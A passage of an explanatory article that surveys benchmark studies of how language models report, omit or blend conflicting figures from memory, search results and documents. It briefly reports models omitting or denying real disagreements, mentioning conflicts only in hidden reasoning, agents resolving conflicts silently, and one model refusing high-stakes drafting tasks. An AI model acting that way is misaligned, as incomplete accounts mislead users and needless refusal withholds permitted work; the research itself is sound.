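| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.8% | 56.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.6% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Kimi-K3, the best of the 32 models, would score about 98 percent on a quiz that accepted either answer, but it gave both answers only about half the time. All 32 models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do better.

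The last two rows show the effect of size. Qwen3.5-397B has about 200 times as many parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) as Qwen3.5-2B. It gave at least one answer to 91 percent of the questions, compared with 19 percent for the small model. But it also gave only one answer more often, on 59 percent of questions compared with 17 percent. When a large model leaves out a disagreement, it usually gives a figure that some source supports, so the omission is harder to spot than a mistake.

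### Ignorance or silence

How to interpret these omissions depends on the prompt. Pan and colleagues told every model that if it recalled "different reputable sources" disagreeing, it should state all the values it recalled and note the disagreement. A model that recalled only one value was to give just that one, and a model that recalled none was to say so instead of guessing. Most omissions on ElephantBench are therefore failures of recall, though a model may also have partly recalled a second figure and left it out to avoid guessing.

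Ordinary users don't add such an instruction, so they would probably see both figures less often than these scores suggest. Some questions also hint that there is more than one answer, in wording few people would use. For example, the *Blind Men and the Elephant* question set includes one about the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic "according to reports that vary significantly on this statistic".

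Even with the instruction, models sometimes left out values they could report. When the small Qwen3.5-4B answered without first writing out its reasoning, it gave both reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death, 4 and 5 August 1962. With reasoning switched on, it gave only 5 August and added that no reputable source reported a different date. The reasoning led it to deny a disagreement it could otherwise describe. This is worse than just leaving out 4 August, because a reader who had seen that date elsewhere would now think it was a mistake.

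Reasoning usually helps larger models. It raised the share of complete answers from 31 to 45 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol and from about 10 to 22 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, an older OpenAI model. The larger Qwen3.5 models gained only 1 to 4 points, and the two smallest got slightly worse. Someone who uses a chatbot's fastest setting may therefore hear about fewer disagreements.

What a model recalls also depends on how often each answer appears on the web. Developers seldom publish their training data, so Pan and colleagues counted supporting pages in a public collection of web text. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of pages supporting the more common answer, measured on a logarithmic scale, was associated with a 10-point fall in complete failures and a 14-point rise in answers that gave only one figure. A one-standard-deviation increase for the less common answer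 was associated with a 15-point rise in complete answers. These are correlations based on a stand-in for the real training data, but they fit the way models learn. A model can learn the common figure from repetition, but it learns that sources disagree only if the other figure is repeated too.

Different models miss different figures, so a second model can turn up a figure that the first one missed, although its agreement with the first would be weak confirmation. For 81 percent of the questions, at least one of the 32 models gave both answers, while no model did for the remaining 206.

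### Which disagreements models recall

GPT-5.6-Sol also sorted the questions by the cause of the disagreement. The percentages are averages over all 32 models, including the small ones.

| Cause | Questions | Both answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement or estimation | 86 | 38.9% |
| Scope or definition | 459 | 30.5% |
| Changes over time or unclear event dates | 291 | 18.3% |
| Contradictory reports | 258 | 18.0% |

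Measurement disagreements come out easiest, which looks encouraging for questions about quantities. But the 86 questions come from only 30 separate disagreements, and some of them overlap. The published set contains at least ten questions about the death toll of the 1918 pandemic, with pairs of answers such as 20 and 50 million or 50 and 100 million. On the pair for which Pan and colleagues give results, 50 million and upwards of 100 million, 30 of the 32 models gave both figures. If all ten questions are in the measurement group and models did equally well on each, the other 76 average about 32 percent:

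(86 × 38.9% − 10 × 93.75%) / 76 ≈ 31.7%

That is barely above the score for differences in definition. One famous uncertain number may account for most of the measurement group's lead.

Pan and colleagues don't report a separate score for numerical questions, but they give the results for a few as examples. The table shows how many of the 32 models gave both figures, one or neither.

| Question | Figures | Both | One | Neither |
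|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the 1918 pandemic | 50 million; upwards of 100 million | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Mother Teresa's birth date | 26 August 1910; 27 August 1910 | 18 | 13 | 1 |
| Discovery of the Laetoli footprints | 1975; 1978 | 0 | 25 | 7 |
| Founding of Grameen Bank | 1974; 1976 | 0 | 27 | 5 |
| Price of the Freedom 251 smartphone | $4; $7 | 0 | 24 | 8 |

Models did well when people writing about a subject usually mention the uncertainty. Articles on the 1918 pandemic often give a range of estimates, so a model can learn of the disagreement from a single page. But writers who give 1974 as the founding year of Grameen Bank seldom mention that others give 1976, so a model would have to combine two pages that don't refer to each other. By this reasoning, the neutron's lifetime should be one of the easier cases, because so many articles are about the conflict. Obscure prices, vote counts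 and dates are harder. On average, the models gave both answers to only 6 percent of questions about consumer products, compared with 39 percent for people, organisations and events.

### Omissions that are correct

A model is sometimes right to give only one answer. ElephantBench treats Honolulu and Mombasa as equally valid answers in at least three questions about Barack Obama's birthplace. A model that replies "Honolulu" gets only partial credit, even though the Mombasa story is false and the prompt asked only for values from reputable sources.

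Other questions have one current answer. Sources report 78 or 80 votes in favour at the first reading of New Zealand's marriage bill, and none of the 32 models gave both. Pan and colleagues say the tally was corrected, so the corrected number alone would be the best answer for most readers. Mother Teresa was born on 26 August and regarded the next day, when she was baptised, as her "true birthday", but someone who asks when she was born needs only 26 August.

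The grading is also lenient in that a model gets full credit for giving both figures even if it doesn't explain why they differ. For example, sources put the deaths in the 1999 Columbine school shooting at 13 or 15, depending on whether they count the two gunmen. The answer "Some reports say 13 and others 15" would earn full credit, even though a reader could take it to mean that the number of deaths is uncertain. The best model's 52.4 percent therefore measures how often it recalled two figures, not how often it gave a good answer.

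### Answers from search results

Retrieved sources make it easier to test whether a model hides a disagreement, because experimenters know which sources the model saw. *WikiContradict* (2024), an early test of this kind, gave five models pairs of contradictory Wikipedia passages and had human judges rate the answers. It reported that all the models struggled to reflect the contradiction, especially when noticing it took some reasoning. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfali and Östling (2025) hid three incompatible statements in long documents and found that models almost always picked one with no sign of doubt.

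Mentioning every difference would be no better. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts differences between sources into five categories, listed in the table, and defines a suitable response to each. Its benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions with an average of about nine Google results each. Two annotators labelled each question separately and resolved their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the result.

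| Category | Questions | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without raising doubts |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Give the newest answer, and mention older ones only as old |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source |

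The team first gave five models each question with its search results and asked for an answer with citations, without mentioning conflicts. One model was tested in two modes. The share of suitable responses ranged from 59 percent for Gemma 3 27B to 68 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. The models were better at finding the right answer than at handling the other answers. When a question had one correct answer, 87 to 92 percent of responses contained it.

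These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. The differences between categories are still informative, since they show which instructions help and which do harm. Another model graded the responses and matched human judgement on 89 of 100 examples, so gaps of a few points mean little. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, the percentages of suitable responses were:

| Category | Ordinary prompt | Classify the conflict first | Given the correct category |
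|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With the ordinary prompt, the model properly described a real disagreement only about a third of the time. Otherwise it tended to give one side, or both sides with a strong bias towards one. When the team had it name the type of conflict before answering, the score doubled to 73 percent. The model could evidently describe a disagreement, but often didn't unless prompted to look for one.

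The extra step might also make models find conflicts that aren't there. The score on questions without a conflict fell by 3.7 points, though that is only six answers and could be chance. Suppose the drop is real, and that a missed conflict and an invented one are equally bad. If a share p of questions involve a real disagreement and the rest involve none, the step breaks even when

37.1p = 3.7(1 − p)

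which gives p ≈ 0.09. It is therefore worthwhile if more than about one question in eleven involves a real disagreement. Someone who asks mostly about settled facts might be better off without it.

The categories don't separate numbers from other answers. Most of Cattan and colleagues' numerical examples involve outdated information, such as how many countries recognise same-sex marriage (35, 37 or 38, depending on the page) or how many planets astronomers have found outside the solar system. On a question about visitors to the International Space Station, one response presented 258 people, as of May 2022, and "over 260", from other sources, as conflicting estimates. A better response gave 279, as of March 2024, and identified the lower figures as older. Models often hedged on such questions when they should have just given the newest number.

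Two good measurements that conflict, such as those of the neutron's lifetime, would fall under conflicting research outcomes. But that category also includes questions such as whether people are fundamentally good or evil, and many of its questions have yes-or-no answers. Its 36 percent is therefore a reason for concern about how models treat disagreements in general, not an estimate of how often they omit a second number. The rate for numbers could be higher or lower.

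In CONFLICTS, the search results differed in some way for 65 percent of the questions. The team chose questions likely to produce differences, so that share is not a reliable estimate of how often everyday search results conflict.

### Conflicts that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Some newer tests compare a model's answer with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Luo, Rath and colleagues published one such test in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026). They chose questions in health, psychology and economics that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, reliably answered correctly from memory. With each question, they then gave the model a realistic document that supported a wrong answer, and so contradicted what the model had answered from memory, and asked for a choice and a short justification.

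Only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. The Gemini model and the two open-weight models mentioned it much more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Many chat services hide the reasoning by default, so their users would miss a conflict mentioned only there. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the conflict more often in its justification than in its reasoning.

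Answers that mentioned the conflict were also much more likely to be correct. In the most common failure, the model adopted the document's false claim without mentioning a conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most and prompted the fewest warnings.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models practical tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a faulty document. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the high-stakes tasks than the other models. GPT-5.4 usually completed the tasks, and when it did, it was the most likely model to correct the faulty claim. When a number is disputed, correcting or explaining it is more useful than refusing the task, because the reader still needs a figure.

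These experiments test what models do when a false document contradicts something they correctly remember, and they aren't mainly about numbers. Models might behave differently when two respectable sources disagree. There is some evidence that picking a source and telling the reader about the conflict are partly separate processes inside a model. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models two conflicting documents and found that the models' internal activity revealed which document the answer would follow, even when the answer read like ordinary fact. Altering that activity could make a model switch documents, but it was less successful at making the model mention the disagreement.

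Whether a model mentions a disagreement also depends on the form of its output. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,383 runs in which a user's stored preferences conflicted with the task instructions given to an agent (a model that can use tools and carry out several steps on its own). The agents mentioned the conflict in 5.1 percent of the runs, stopped to ask in 5.9 percent and disclosed nothing in 89.0 percent. In most runs the agent settled the conflict by calling a tool, and nearly all of those runs produced no text. These conflicts were between instructions rather than figures, but an agent that finds two populations for a city and writes one into a spreadsheet cell would also leave the disagreement unmentioned.

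### Research agents and search assistants

Research agents run many searches and write long reports, so they have more opportunities to find conflicting statistics and to omit them. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, examined 100 reports from each of two systems. GPT-5 judged that the agent had overlooked contradictory sources or relied too heavily on one source in 10 reports by Open Deep Research, which ran on GPT-5, and in 23 by Step Deep Research, which ran on Step-3.5-Flash.

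Those rates are shares of all reports, including any whose sources didn't conflict, so they may understate how often agents mishandle a conflict when there is one. If only 30 of the 100 topics had turned up a contradiction, 10 failures would mean that the agent mishandled up to a third of them. Of the 23 Step Deep Research reports with this failure, 18 also contained claims that the retrieved sources didn't support, as did 9 of the 10 from Open Deep Research. A report that ignores a conflict is therefore also worth checking for invented figures.

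A search assistant can also make a disputed number look better supported than it is. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, an assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had passed Tencent's own check for correctness, but 33.2 percent cited several pages that went back to a single origin. This is the same mistake as counting ten news stories about one gravity experiment as ten measurements.

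Their scoring scheme shows why correctness alone is a poor test. Four answers can all give the year 1945 and still deserve different marks: one cites two independent sources, another cites three copies of the same source, a third leaves out a retrieved page that gives a different year, and a fourth cites that page as if it supported 1945. The scheme has a separate outcome for a missed conflict, then checks whether an answer names the sources on each side and weighs their authority and date. Very few real answers reached those later checks, so the team had to construct most of its examples of conflict handling. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model recognises a badly handled conflict, but it can't measure how often Yuanbao's users come across one.

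Two other tests come closer to numerical work, though neither separately measures whether a model mentions the disagreement. *DRNOISE* (July 2026) gave research agents tasks they could solve from detailed records, then added one plausible document that stated a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that had done best without the document, on numerical tasks as well as others. Because the records were reliable and the added document was not, the right response was to check the document's claim against the records and reject it. An agent that reported both answers as equally credible would also have failed.

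*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, May 2026) tested three agents on 70 business tasks whose files contained deliberate flaws, such as tables in different units and footnotes that contradicted the main text. Former consultants and automatic checks accepted 15.7 percent of the reports from OpenAI's o3-deep-research and 12.9 percent each from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those scores cover every kind of error, from bad arithmetic to missing files. An agent that noticed a contradictory footnote and used the right figure without telling the client would score the same on that point as one that explained the discrepancy, unless the checks for that task required an explanation.

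## Which number models give when they give only one

A model that gives one figure without mentioning that sources disagree can copy the figure from a source, repeat it from memory, or blend several figures into a number that no source reported. Readers can trace a copied figure to its publisher, but they can't do that with a blended one.

### Four colleagues and one estimate

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that forced models to give one number. For *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote workplace message threads in which four sources give conflicting estimates and a colleague then asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. In one thread, an investment team wants to know what share of its customers a company keeps, and the sources are a senior partner, a bank, the team's own analyst and an executive at one of the customers. The other threads concern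 the return on an advertising campaign and the share of a county's population that has a disease.

The analyst's message came in six versions. The simplest gave only a figure, 75 percent, from a model of customer losses. Three others added a sensible description of the method (18 months of data on 2,400 accounts), paired with either a sound confidence interval, an impossible one or no statistics. The last two described the method in jargon that didn't fit the task, one with statistics and one without. Pradhan and Goley also varied which sources agreed, who disclosed a conflict of interest and whether the partner's message signalled seniority. That made 2,304 combinations per thread, and they ran each one 20 times. The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think, all since overtaken by newer models.

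They scored each answer by how far it moved towards the analyst:

score = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the mean of the other sources. Suppose the analyst says 75 percent, the partner 45, the bank 48 and the customer 45, so that c is 46. If the model answers 62 percent, its score is

(62 − 46) / (75 − 46) = 16/29 ≈ 0.55

A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the dissenting analyst. Anything in between is a blend. The plain average of four figures always scores 0.25, so a higher score means the model gave the analyst's figure more than an equal share of the weight.

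### What moved the estimate

When the analyst alone disagreed with the other three, a figure given without a method or statistics scored only about 0.11 on average across the six models. The same figure scored 0.56 with a sensible method and sound statistics, and 0.51 with the same method but impossible statistics. In the retention example, those scores correspond to answers of 49, 62 and 61 percent.

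The impossible interval ran from 74.97 to 75.03 percent. With 2,400 accounts, sampling error alone gives an interval of about 73.3 to 76.7 percent, and the precision the analyst reported would require roughly eight million accounts. Such an interval should get no more credit than no interval. Pradhan and Goley calculate that, beyond the effect of describing the method, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much pull as sound ones. Together with the scores above, this implies that the description alone scored about 0.39, so it accounted for most of the pull whether the statistics were sound or impossible.

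Jargon that didn't fit the task had little effect on the estimates. A disclosed conflict of interest changed the average score by only 0.018, and the partner's seniority had no measurable effect. An intelligence analyst would have to consider what might bias each source, but these models mostly responded to how the analysis was described.

### Flaws that models can find

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's message by itself and asked it to check for statistical problems. The models identified the impossible retention interval 95 to 100 percent of the time. The flaw in the disease estimate was a correlation too high for that kind of data. Five models found it 75 to 97 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 found it 20 percent of the time.

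The advertising flaw was much harder to spot. The analyst compared 14 regions, seven with the campaign and seven without, and reported a p-value of 0.00003. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the test can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The models caught this 0 to 23 percent of the time. A model can't discount a result for a flaw it doesn't recognise, so the advertising results are weak evidence that models ignore flaws they recognise.

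The retention thread reflects less badly on the models than the 74 percent average suggests. A separate measure compares how far the average estimate moved when each source switched between its high and low figures. The analyst's share of the total movement for Opus was 60 percent with a method alone, 72 percent with sound statistics and 60 percent with impossible ones. The shares were 44, 66 and 44 percent for Sonnet, and 45, 62 and 46 percent for GPT-5.4. These three models gave the analyst almost no extra weight for the impossible interval, which is the right response. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo gave more than half as much extra weight for it as for a sound one.

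The disease thread best supports Pradhan and Goley's argument. When Opus saw the message alone, it identified the impossible correlation 96 percent of the time. In the thread, however, the analyst's share of the movement was 84 percent with the impossible correlation, compared with 75 percent with the sound one.

Models sometimes noticed a flaw while reasoning about a thread and used the figure anyway. The five models whose reasoning was available questioned the retention interval in 12 to 29 percent of runs, and the other two flaws in at most about 6 percent. When the Claude models questioned the retention interval, they still endorsed the analyst 48 to 77 percent of the time. In one run, Sonnet called the interval suspicious and then settled on 52 to 55 percent, close to the analyst's 49 percent and well below the other sources' average of about 82 percent.

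To look for a cause, Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo. Classifiers trained on one thread could detect whether the analyst's method suited the task in another, with accuracy scores of 0.83 and 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. They couldn't detect whether the statistics were possible (0.52 and 0.56). When the models read the analyst's message alone, the scores for impossible statistics were 0.87 and 0.88, although this measure also gives high scores to classifiers that are consistently wrong. The two models therefore seem to lack a general signal for bad statistics while combining sources, which would explain why they don't act on one.

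### Why warnings lowered trust in sound statistics too

Instructing the model to think critically about the sources made little difference. Instructing it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered the average score by 0.14 for impossible statistics, but also by 0.10 for sound ones. A third instruction listed the kinds of flaw to look for, such as an interval too narrow for its sample.

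| Model | Sound, no warning | Sound, checklist | Impossible, no warning | Impossible, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When asked to look for problems in single messages, all six models criticised every sound claim as well as every flawed one. This suggests that sound statistics suffered because a warning leads a model to raise objections whether or not anything is wrong, and the model then discounts good evidence because of them. The checklist cut Sonnet's score for sound statistics by 0.30, which is almost 9 percentage points in the retention example.

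The checklist widened the gap between every model's trust in sound statistics and its trust in impossible ones, from 0.04 to 0.18 on average, and GPT-5.4 came close to the desired behaviour. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no warning produced selective judgement, which is true if a selective model must lower its trust in impossible statistics and leave its trust in sound ones unchanged. The checklist isn't a practical defence, because whoever writes it has to know the flaw in advance. It also made Qwen and OLMo rely more on the impossible statistics.

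### Blends or a mixture of choices

A model with an average score of 0.56 could answer 62 percent every time, or it could answer 75 percent in 56 runs out of 100 and 46 percent in the rest. Pradhan and Goley report averages, not the distribution of individual answers, so the score doesn't show that the model blends the two figures.

Pradhan and Goley print a few single answers, which include both copied figures and blends. Opus, OLMo and Qwen each gave exactly the analyst's 75 percent in one retention run. In a disease run, the analyst had said 10.5 percent and the other sources 2.5, 3.0 and 2.8, and Opus answered 8.5, a blend that no source had reported. Pradhan and Goley picked these runs to show models endorsing flawed statistics, so they can't be used to estimate how common each type is.

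Pradhan and Goley got a better clue from a separate test, which asked models which source they would rely on most instead of asking for a number. When the lone analyst gave sound statistics, GPT-5.4 named the analyst in essentially every run, yet its average score in the estimation task was 0.58. Copying the source it rated highest would have given a score of about 1. It could have averaged 0.58 by copying the other side in about 42 percent of runs, but it almost never rated any of those sources highest, so blending is the simpler explanation. Across all runs, the six models named the analyst about 95 percent of the time but gave the analyst only 56 percent of the weight.

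An average weight may not describe any particular answer. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared models that saw the evidence itself with models that read only a rate reported by a source. Models that counted the evidence in their reasoning gave it the weight that probability theory prescribes. Models given only a reported rate applied different rules in different runs, and the average weight did not show these differences.

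The instructions in Pradhan and Goley's experiment also encouraged blending. They described the assistant's role as helping the team "aggregate" estimates and asked the model to explain how it had weighted the sources. They also required a single number, so a model couldn't give two figures or a range as its estimate. The experiment therefore shows how models blend when asked to, but it can't show how often they would do so unprompted. There was no true value, so nobody can say whether a given blend was accurate.

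The sources may also disagree less than they appear to, because the customer's figure covered only large business accounts, while the analyst's data seem to have covered all types of customer.

### Institutions, repetition and position

When sources don't describe their methods, models use other cues. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fact, such as the budget or date of birth of an invented organisation, place or person. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't answer from memory. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added the names of invented sources to the tables. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social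 media accounts with more followers.

Repetition could overturn that ranking. In three tests, a government table faced a claim from social media:

- When two different users each posted the same table, every model switched to the users' answer. The average shift was about 34 points.
- When one user's table appeared twice, every model switched again, with an average shift of about 30 points.
- When two users' names stood above a single table, the models stayed with the government, and the average shift was only about 6 points.

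These models responded to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. A statistician would want nearly the opposite, since copies add no evidence. A search that returns several copies of one press release could pull a model's answer towards the figure in that release, even if the model never calculates an average.

The order of the sources matters too. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven small models a written summary and a series of measurements that supported opposite predictions. The models generally did better when the correct source came last. They also made better use of dates than of explicit signs that a source was unreliable, such as a note that its observations were corrupted. The Qwen models tended to follow the numbers, while Llama and Mistral tended to follow the text.

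Each experiment offered only two answers, so no model could have blended them. The results show which cues influence a model's choice between two answers. The same cues may well affect how much weight each answer gets in a blend, but neither experiment tested that.

### The user's figure against a document's

A user who asks about a number often already has one in mind. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions in arithmetic and everyday knowledge. Before each question they inserted a claim about the answer and attributed it to the user, a document or both.

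Documents had somewhat more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training strengthened this preference, but it almost disappeared when the claims came with natural-sounding context. When the user and a document contradicted each other, their effects largely cancelled out, and the model's confidence in the right answer stayed about the same.

Most models weren't good at telling a helpful claim from a harmful one. When a model was wrong, it switched to a correct claim 78 to 90 percent of the time on average, but when it was right, it kept its answer against a wrong claim only 31 to 41 percent of the time. For a disputed quantity, "I read that it's 888 seconds, is that right?" may therefore get a different answer from "How long does a neutron last?" The models tested were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen3, and stronger models may keep correct answers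 more often.

### A document against the model's memory

Whether a model repeats a document's number also depends on how far that number is from the model's own. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, each with a document containing an altered answer. For most numerical questions, the altered answer was the true figure multiplied by a factor from 0.1 to 10. When a model's remembered answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61 percent of the time and the then-current Claude Opus 31 percent. All the models followed the document less often as the altered number moved further from the one they remembered, and when they had been more confident in their own answer.

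These results show little sign that models average conflicting numbers. When a model's memory was correct and the one document it was given was wrong, the answer matched neither in 7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 10 percent for Claude Opus and 26 percent for Llama 3. Those shares include ordinary mistakes, so averages must have been rarer still.

Newer models still repeat plausible errors more often than absurd ones, but they repeat many absurd ones too. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, had 14 models solve arithmetic problems by running short programs, and tampered with the output. The models passed on the wrong result 35.5 percent of the time when it was off by a factor of up to two, and 24.5 percent when it was off by about 2 to 100. In web searches, they adopted 68.0 percent of plausible wrong answers and 36.9 percent of invented, implausible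 ones. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible ones. Even on questions these four had answered correctly without searching, they adopted the wrong answer 33 to 40 percent of the time.

How a number reaches a model can matter more than the number's size. Six of the models adopted wrong results 40.2 percent of the time when the results came from a program they had run, but only 1.8 percent of the time when the user supplied the same output. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the model had access to a tool, so trust doesn't explain the whole gap. For web searches, how the results reached the model made little difference.

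How well a model has learned a fact also affects which number it gives. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), when a model had learned a fact well, it quickly began to reject altered documents as their errors grew. For facts it had learned only weakly, it agreed with the document more than 70 percent of the time, even when the error was extreme. Disputed quantities are often obscure, so a model's memory may offer little protection against wrong figures in documents.

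Some models abstain when the instructions allow it. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Llama model answered 267 questions correctly on its own. When it was also given a misleading passage, it answered correctly 12 percent of the time and incorrectly 20 percent of the time, and otherwise abstained. But the reader may still see the wrong figure when a model abstains. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that 58 percent of the answers that adopted altered content also gave no definite conclusion. Typically, they quoted the altered value and then described the evidence as insufficient.

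### How the weights compare with professional ones

The evidence for averaging is therefore limited to threads in which several people give estimates and the instructions ask for one combined number. Models probably do average in that situation. When a single document contradicts a model's memory, the model mostly chooses one figure or the other. No experiment here tests the case that matters most for everyday questions, in which a user asks for a quantity, a search finds two credible figures and the model can answer in any form.

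The retention example compares the blends with professional methods. The analyst's sound interval, 72 to 78 percent, implies a standard error of about 1.5 points. The other sources gave no standard errors, so the table uses an assumed 3 points for each. The model scores are averages over all three threads, converted to fit the retention example.

| Rule | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the four figures | 0.02 | 46.5% |
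| Models, bare claim | 0.11 | 49% |
| Random effects | 0.25 | 53% |
| Models, method and impossible interval | 0.51 | 61% |
| Models, method and sound interval | 0.56 | 62% |
| Inverse-variance weights, sound interval | 0.56 | 62% |
| Inverse-variance weights, impossible interval | 1.00 | 75% |

With sound statistics, the models' average matches inverse-variance weighting, but only because of the assumed 3 points. If the other sources were as precise as the analyst, each source would deserve a quarter of the weight and the answer would be 53 percent. The last row is more informative because an interval 100 times narrower should give its source either nearly all the weight or very little, depending on whether one believes it. The models' average score barely moved. They gave weight to the presence of an interval but paid little attention to its width, although three of them discounted the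 impossible one in the retention thread.

The models also left out the uncertainty that a physicist or meta-analyst would report with the number. On the same assumptions, the Particle Data Group's method gives 62 ± 8 percent with a scale factor of 7.3, and random effects give 53 ± 9 percent. Either result would show the reader that the sources conflict badly. Three of the figures are between 45 and 48 and the fourth is 75, so the best answer would give both positions.

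Some models can weight by precision in simpler tasks. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, had nine models estimate lengths, positions and distances from a text description, an image or both. In one task, many models relied less on the image when it was blurred. Llama 4 Maverick made smaller errors than ideal inverse-variance weighting of its separate text and image estimates would have. GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from text, but when it also got the image, it gave too much weight to its much poorer visual estimate.

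Models can also give weight to a source that deserves none. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered four-option questions after reading a prediction from an adviser with a stated success rate. An adviser who is right 25 percent of the time does no better than guessing, so the prediction should have no effect, but both models moved substantially towards it. They did so even when the adviser was right 0 percent of the time, which should have ruled out the predicted option.

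The right weight for a source depends on how much the model already knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models and found that equally reliable sources could improve a model's answers to questions it found hard and worsen its answers to questions it found easy. No rule based only on the source was best for any of the models. A fixed instruction such as "always prefer the document" can't adjust for what the model knows, but inverse-variance weighting does if it includes the model's own estimate with a realistic error estimate, and if the model's memory didn't come from the same source.

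## Testing models and improving how they handle disagreement

Developers can train a model to report disagreements only if their tests detect when it omits one, and the usual factuality scores don't. To calculate such a score, a program splits an answer into separate claims and passes each claim that it finds support for in any of a set of documents. "A neutron lasts 888 seconds" passes because an article about beam experiments supports it, and "878 seconds" passes because an article about bottle experiments does. An answer that gives both figures scores no higher than an answer that gives only one.

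Tests with a single correct answer have a different gap, since they can exclude the widest disagreements between sources and treat narrower ones as settled. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes a question set whose developers removed numerical questions if the sources differed from the listed answer by more than 5 percent, which cut the set from 1,117 questions to 1,073. That is sensible in a test of memory, but a question about the neutron's lifetime would have stayed in with one right answer, because its two values are only 1.2 percent apart.

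A correctness score can barely change when a model stops telling readers that its sources disagree. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, built a system that looks for contradictions among retrieved documents and notes them in its answer. When they removed the notes, a grading model's rating for transparency fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5, while correctness fell only from 71.4 to 70.1 percent.

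### How ConflictScore works

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that keeps the documents apart. A language model splits the answer into claims, then compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Two formulas summarise the labels:

CS-C = (claims that some documents support and others contradict) / (all claims)

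CS-R = average over all claims of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

Here D⁺ is the number of documents that support a claim and D⁻ the number that contradict it. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a search returns three pages that give the bottle lifetime and one that gives the beam lifetime, and a model answers: "Physicists trap neutrons to time them. A free neutron lasts 878 seconds on average. It decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino."

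| Claim | Support | Contradict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists trap neutrons to time them | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The lifetime is 878 seconds | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The decay products | 4 | 0 | 0 |

One claim in three is in conflict, so CS-C is 0.33, and CS-R is 0.25/3 ≈ 0.08. An ordinary factuality score would be a perfect 1. If the answer had given 888 seconds, CS-C would be the same but CS-R would rise to 0.25, because three pages would contradict the claim. An answer therefore scores better on CS-R when it gives the figure that more pages repeat, even if those pages all copied it from one press release. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives every document equal weight.

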